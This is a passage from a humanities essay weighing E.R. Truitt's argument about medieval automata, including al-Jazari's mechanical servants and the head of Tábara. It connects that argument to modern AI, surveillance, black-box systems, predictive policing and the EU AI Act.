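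Truitt then challenges the common claims that AI is an innovation and that it will change society for the better. She replies that artificial servants and spies are thousands of years old, and that "no technology is revolutionary or transformative" if people use it to strengthen those already in charge. She ends more hopefully, suggesting that knowing the older stories might help people imagine machines that look and act differently, including some that would "liberate the disempowered".

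In this argument, the person to fear is the machine's owner. Truitt mentions the Czech writer Karel Čapek only because he introduced the word "robot" for artificial slaves, although the robots in his 1920 play rise up and kill almost everyone. None of the automata in her essay turns on its master. In one Buddhist tale, a visiting artist mistakes an artificial serving girl for a human being and destroys it by forcing himself on it. The emphasis on owners suits the medieval material well, since the head of Tábara is dangerous to Jews when it works exactly as its owner wants.

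### Perfect servants

Truitt's list of a machine's virtues reads like a list of what masters find lacking in human servants. Al-Jazari's book is a good test of this view because it gives instructions for building mechanical servants. Balafrej (2022), in *Automated Slaves, Ambivalent Images, and Noneffective Machines in Al-Jazari’s Compendium*, quotes Truitt's phrase "perfectly obedient servants" and finds that the book both confirms and casts doubt on the idea.

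Half of al-Jazari's fifty devices contain human figures, and most of these figures represent slaves or other people of low rank. On his model boat, the musicians and a sailor move while the king and his companions sit still. He designed one automatic pitcher so that his patron could avoid dealing with a female servant.

But a slave still had to bring the pitcher in, set it on a pedestal by the basin and stand aside. Another machine, a figure of a slave that poured water over the patron's hands, needed a real slave to carry it under his arm and raise its right hand to open the valve. Balafrej finds at least nine such cases, and argues that the machines probably made the slaves at court more visible.

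Truitt could accept nearly all of this, since she calls the perfect servant a fantasy. It is harder to reconcile with her claim about real machines. Nobody has found any of al-Jazari's devices, and the only evidence that he built them is his own word. If he did, they poured drinks and impressed guests with help from the people they were supposed to replace. This served a ruler's prestige but gave him little extra control over anyone.

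Balafrej also doubts that a mechanical slave stood for endless submission, because skilled slaves at these courts could rise. According to an eleventh-century Persian handbook on government, a slave could become a cup-bearer only from his sixth year of service, and the most skilled and loyal might go on to govern a province. She argues that a fixed division between master and slave does not fit such a world. Yet the same facts could support Truitt, because a ruler whose human cup-bearer might later govern a province had an extra reason to enjoy owning a mechanical one that could not rise.

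The claim that the machines never make a mistake needs a different test, because a storyteller can make it true by saying so. Alardin's guards pick out virgins correctly because the poet decided they would. In the *Perlesvaus*, by contrast, the clubmen kept swinging their clubs on behalf of the man who had captured their castle, so they did their job faultlessly but were useless to their owners. Truitt allows for some of this when she calls the machines only "theoretically superior".

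A real detector makes errors, and counting them requires comparing its answers with facts from another source. This would have been hard to do with the head of Tábara, which was valued for exposing Jews whom no one knew to be Jewish. If it had accused a Christian, bystanders would have seen the same thing they saw when it was right. The stories therefore leave out a serious harm that real judging machines can cause, the punishment of people they have wrongly identified. This strengthens Truitt's case against surveillance, because a ruler who believes that a machine can judge perfectly may trust one that makes errors.

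### Whose stories, and whose machines

Poets wrote courtly romances for rulers and nobles, which helps explain why the machines in them serve rulers and nobles. Poets writing for millers might have imagined machines that caught landlords cheating. Gulizia thinks Truitt could have made more of the fact that the stories of Troy and Rome gave the ruling families of France and Norman England a distinguished ancestry. On that view, the marvels of the Trojan court were part of an inheritance that the audience claimed. The romances' audience explains why the fictional machines belong to elites, but it doesn't show that machines in general favour elites.

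Haniford uses the head of Tábara to argue that the appeal of such objects went beyond the court. The example widens the sample, but Alonso Tostado was a learned churchman describing a device that exposed a minority, so his story is no closer to the view of the people the machine watched. In a talk at the University of Pennsylvania, Balafrej (2025) described a book project that may help more, because it looks outside the courts and considers the labour that went into the machines, which technical manuals written for princes tend to obscure.

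There is also historical evidence that wealthy people wanted minds they could own. In *Slaves and Other “Artificial Intelligences”* (2026), the classicist Jacqueline Arthur-Montagne describes Calvisius Sabinus, a rich Roman who owned slaves trained to memorise the Greek poets. They supplied him with verses to repeat at dinner, and he insisted that he knew whatever anyone in his household knew. The senator Herodes Atticus raised 24 slave boys, each named after a letter, to help his son learn the alphabet. Arthur-Montagne concludes that the fantasy of effortless intelligence has always depended on hidden labour.

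These cases support Truitt's view that the wish for perfect service comes from people used to being served. But calling the slaves artificial intelligence is a metaphor, and it risks repeating the owners' idea that slaves were equipment. Not all the rich shared Sabinus's taste, and his friends teased him that it would be cheaper to buy the books and learn them himself.

Besson regrets that *Medieval Robots* covers only the Latin West, although its title implies the Middle Ages in general. He wanted Truitt to examine not only Western writers' ideas about the East but also how common the machines really were there. He imagines a connected history running from Song China, where engineers developed a mechanism later used in clocks, to the inventor al-Muradi in Muslim Spain.

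The later essay partly answers him. It covers mechanical figures at the court of the Chinese ruler Wu in the seventh century, Sanskrit accounts of automata at Indian courts, and the Arabic engineers who improved on Greek designs. According to her University of Pennsylvania staff page, Truitt studies how scientific objects and ideas travelled across Eurasia and North Africa, and is working on a book comparing Latin Christian, Byzantine and Islamic courts. But the essay gives most of these places only a sentence or two. Balafrej's work on a single Arabic manuscript shows what such a brief survey can miss, since the slaves who carried al-Jazari's machines appear only in the operating instructions.

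### An old wish and a new machine

Truitt's move from the Middle Ages to AI could also be called anachronistic. Gulizia warns historians against treating old automata as symbols of industrial-age worries about artificial life. He directs this mainly at writing about the eighteenth century, and he praises Truitt for showing that people were arguing about automata long before then. But he objects when her book jumps at the end to the seventeenth-century thinkers Thomas Hobbes and Robert Boyle, a much shorter jump than the one to AI, because this could make medieval automata look "more modern than they are". He would first place them in the context of diplomatic gifts.

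Truitt does not think that every age saw the same thing in these machines. She says that different settings "supply different meanings to the same story". In her example, a king and his court in the *Book of Liezi*, an early Taoist text, admire the skill of a man who makes an artificial person. In later European tales about the philosophers Albertus Magnus and René Descartes, ignorant people destroy the learned man's automaton because they fear it.

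Truitt's vocabulary is less careful. Her use of "robot" is easy to defend against Besson's complaint that a robot needs electronics and computing, since Čapek's robots had neither and she uses the word for artificial servants. Calling so many of these objects "intelligent machines" is harder to defend, because Camille's archer reacts to a puff of breath, and the copper boys in the emir's tomb hit each other all day whether or not anyone is there.

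Truitt's closing claim that "these objects are not new" raises a larger difficulty. People already wished for such figures in 1165, but nobody in France could build one that watched a room full of courtiers, and nobody anywhere could build one that knew their thoughts. People also dreamed of flying for thousands of years, and they learned very little from those dreams about what air travel would do to the world.

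The stories may still have had an influence. Bory, Natale and Trudel (2021) cite Truitt's work for the idea that such tales fed the western imagination for centuries. But more recent history is a better guide to who controls AI now. *An introduction to the history of AI* connects AI with industrialisation, militarism, colonialism, capitalism and management. These left behind armies and companies that can buy the technology, and ways of organising work that are still in use. Although a medieval poem can show that rulers once enjoyed the thought of a perfect watcher, it cannot explain why a particular police force bought a surveillance system.

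Truitt's definition of "transformative" also seems to conflict with her own list of the advantages of a mechanical guard. She reserves the word for technology that does more than strengthen the people in power, so by her definition a ruler's perfect guard is not transformative. But a king with human guards has to pay them, treat them tolerably, and worry that they will refuse an order or join his enemies. If machines free him from these constraints, the same man is still king, but his subjects have lost one of the few limits on what he can do to them. In the Omnia interview, Truitt adds that people use such objects to "acquire" power as well as to consolidate it, which would also change who rules.

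Truitt's premises therefore support a stronger warning than hers, that AI that serves the powerful could transform society for the worse. This objection doesn't undermine her doubts about the promised benefits, since an entirely new machine can still fail to help the people it watches.

Truitt gives no example from the older stories of a machine that frees people. The closest may be Aristotle's remark, which Balafrej discusses, that slaves would no longer be needed if automata existed. This could mean that the slaves would go free, or only that their masters would no longer need them. Balafrej finds something more promising in the pictures in a 1206 copy of al-Jazari's book. The instructions are for a servant made of copper plates, but the painter shows a young man in a fur-trimmed hat who looks like a living person. The picture draws attention to the worker whom the machine was supposed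 to make unnecessary.

### Black boxes and hidden facts

In April 2026, the journal *Social Science Computer Review* published *Intelligent Artifice* (2026), an introduction to four essays on the long history of AI. It lists AI's "liberatory potential" and its old association with deception among their subjects. Two of the essays have little to do with rulers. *The Human Soul and its Deceptions* (2026) discusses Descartes's argument that an automaton could never pass for an intelligent human, and *Writing as an 18th-Century Automaton* (2026) uses a Swiss writing automaton to treat AI as part of the history of writing.

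*The Black Box, Animated Idols, and Racialization* (2026) deals more directly with power. A black box is a device whose inner workings are hidden from the people who deal with it. The essay argues that such devices, and complaints about them, go back to the medieval Mediterranean, where Latin and Arabic writers often discussed machines that nobody could see into. It is evidently by Balafrej, since UCLA's *Lamia Balafrej* lists her 2026 article on the black box and racialization, the process of sorting people into races.

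Secrecy gives a machine's owner an advantage that Truitt doesn't list. People can hardly argue with a verdict without knowing how the machine reached it. Fear of hidden workings can also be used against people. According to *Whence AI Apostle Ron?*, a Patheos blog post that applies *Medieval Robots* to chatbots, opponents of church reform accused Gerbert of dealing with demons. He was an easy target because his learning came partly from Muslim scholars, and the legend of his talking head grew from these accusations.

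The same post points out that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are black boxes in two ways. Companies keep the details from their competitors, and even the people who build a model cannot always explain its behavior. Only the secrecy has a close match in the romances. A knight may not know what drives the copper figure in front of him, but the enchanter who made it does, and another learned man can often switch it off. If the makers of an AI system do not fully understand it, its owner cannot assume that it will obey. Truitt's focus on owners is useful, but any account of AI's dangers should also include machines that fail or disobey their owners.

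Haniford's comparison between the head of Tábara and "preventative policing" fits how people sell these technologies better than it fits the machines themselves. In Tostado's account, the head announced what a person already was, without any records to learn from, whereas predictive policing software uses past records to estimate where crimes will happen or who may commit them. If officers used to stop one group more often, the records will reflect that, and the software may send officers back to the same people.

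The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which came after Truitt's essay, is a closer match. It bans, with limited exceptions, systems that use biometric data such as images of faces to infer an individual's religious beliefs or sex life. The ban would cover a modern version of the head of Tábara that worked from faces, and a camera at Alardin's tent that claimed to recognise virgins. It applies regardless of a system's accuracy, so even a detector as accurate as the ones in the stories would be illegal.
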